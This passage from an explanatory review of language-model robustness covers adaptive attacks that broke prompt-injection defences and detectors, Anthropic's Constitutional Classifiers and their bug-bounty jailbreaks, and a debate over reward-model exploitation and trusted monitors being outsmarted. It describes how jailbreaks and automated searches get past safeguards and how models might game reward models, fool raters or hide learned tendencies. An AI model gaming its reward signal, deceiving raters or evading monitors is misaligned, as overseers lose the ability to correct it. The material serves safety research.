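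| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from doing a hidden test task | near 0% | every case |

The study also tested four detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. Three failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. Another defence, MELON, relies partly on a hidden check. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker did.

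These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely followed each original paper's own tests. They also don't measure how easily an ordinary criminal could break a defence. For example, the automated search could see the confidence score of a detector it was attacking, which a real attacker might not. However, more than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest, with only limited feedback. At least one person succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. With images, by contrast, programs had been far better than people at finding attacks.

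Training on a fixed collection of attacks failed for language models much as it had for image classifiers. In 2018, adversarial training against freshly made attacks had survived testing, but none of the 12 language-model defences did. Nasr and colleagues thought language-model defences were tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. Researchers already knew how to test a defence properly, but most people who built defences for language models were not doing it.

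### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic has added separate classifiers around its language models instead of relying on the models to resist every attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which one classifier reads the user's message and another reads the model's answer as the model writes it, and can stop the answer at any token. Both are language models fine-tuned to output a score for "harmful". Another model generates their training examples from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. When a new danger appears, developers can change the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

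Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that reliably get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need many detailed and correct answers to make such a weapon, so one leaked answer matters much less than a method that works reliably. This goal is easier to measure than general harmlessness, and it is close to what Schwinn and colleagues recommended.

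Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by classifiers, with prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no one got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

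Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, introduced a much cheaper system. Its main classifier reads each answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. To save money, it reads only exchanges that a simpler check finds suspicious. That check is a linear probe, one of the simple tools that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also found useful. The probe takes activations that the guarded model has already computed and outputs

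p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is a list of activations from every layer, w and b are learned, and σ converts the total to a probability. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't stop an answer.

Suppose the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. An intermediate design used a small language model for the first check, which took about a third as much compute and passed on 10% of exchanges, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. For the exchanges it passes on, the system combines the probe's score with the main classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more accurate than either alone.

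In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
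| The same, after a check by a small language model | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| The same, after a check by a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compared their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the difference. The figure for serious weaknesses in the final system is based on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, the expected number of successes in that many attempts would be 3.7, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none.

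Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the intermediate design with the small language model, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Sharma and colleagues compared their layers of defense to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But an attacker can search for inputs that every layer misses. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones, and concluded that adding more detectors would not solve the problem.

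Layers of defense can still make an attack slower and less rewarding. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attack methods of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers, and both made the model less capable. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other.

This goal is more modest than that of Mądry and colleagues, who wanted a single image classifier that no change within the budget could fool. Certified defences could sometimes prove this for particular inputs. Anthropic's system has no such proof, and its developers expect some attacks to succeed. They try to keep those attacks rare, difficult and of limited use.

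### Whether alignment needs robust judges

Some alignment researchers worry more about the model itself acting as the attacker during training than about people misusing it through jailbreaks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an article from the nonprofit FAR.AI, applied its warning about vulnerable helper systems to reward models. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible answers. The best answer deserves and gets a 10, and the model's only error is to give one bad answer a 12. Someone who checks answers at random will probably miss the error, but training that maximizes the score will lead to that bad answer.

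FAR.AI rated the risk as high for human feedback and debate, and as low to medium for training that imitates human examples and for tools that only inspect a finished model. It estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve robustness before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. FAR.AI acknowledged that these were subjective guesses, but it had evidence that better performance doesn't automatically bring robustness. Its researchers had trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

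Critics replied that a flawed reward model mostly makes training less efficient. If people keep rating the language model's latest answers, they will see the bad answer that scored 12 and mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the language model currently gives. Developers also usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how much it can exploit any one error. On this view, poor robustness means developers need more human ratings, and they already have commercial reasons to use ratings efficiently.

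The disagreement is mainly about how many more human ratings are needed to correct the reward model. If each correction fixes many related errors, a few rounds may be enough. If each fixes only one, people may have to find almost all the errors, and the reward model saves little work. FAR.AI's side expected ratings to run short once models were learning to outperform people, because that would take much more training. They also worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could create a tendency that later training only teaches the model to hide. Critics thought reward model errors would mostly produce visibly poor answers, and that it would be more dangerous if a model learned to fool the human raters.

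The 2025 tests support part of FAR.AI's argument. Nasr and colleagues' automated search used a detector's score as feedback, much as training uses a reward model's score, and it usually found a way past the detector. They also found that the language models used to judge whether attacks had worked could be fooled, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. But the detectors stayed fixed during the search, so these experiments did not test the critics' argument, which depends on correcting the judge as training proceeds. Redwood did retrain its classifier between attacks. Failures became harder to find but did not disappear, which fits both views.

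Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first, because researchers had made very limited progress on adversarial examples in ten years and over 9,000 papers. FAR.AI similarly preferred alignment methods that still work when some of the networks involved are vulnerable.

*High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk Noam Brown gave on Stephen McAleer's behalf, describes McAleer's preference for the opposite strategy, which is to spend far more computing power on making the judge robust. One network would learn to produce work that cheats while appearing honest, and another would learn to catch it. Mądry and colleagues used the same min-max formulation for images. McAleer also expects small, trusted models to fail as monitors once the models they monitor can outsmart them. Brown disagreed on that point because checking work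 can be easier than doing it.

McAleer's method needs a reliable way to tell during training whether the judge was fooled. Some tasks have one, but developers would have to hope that the judge stays robust on tasks where nobody can check the answer.
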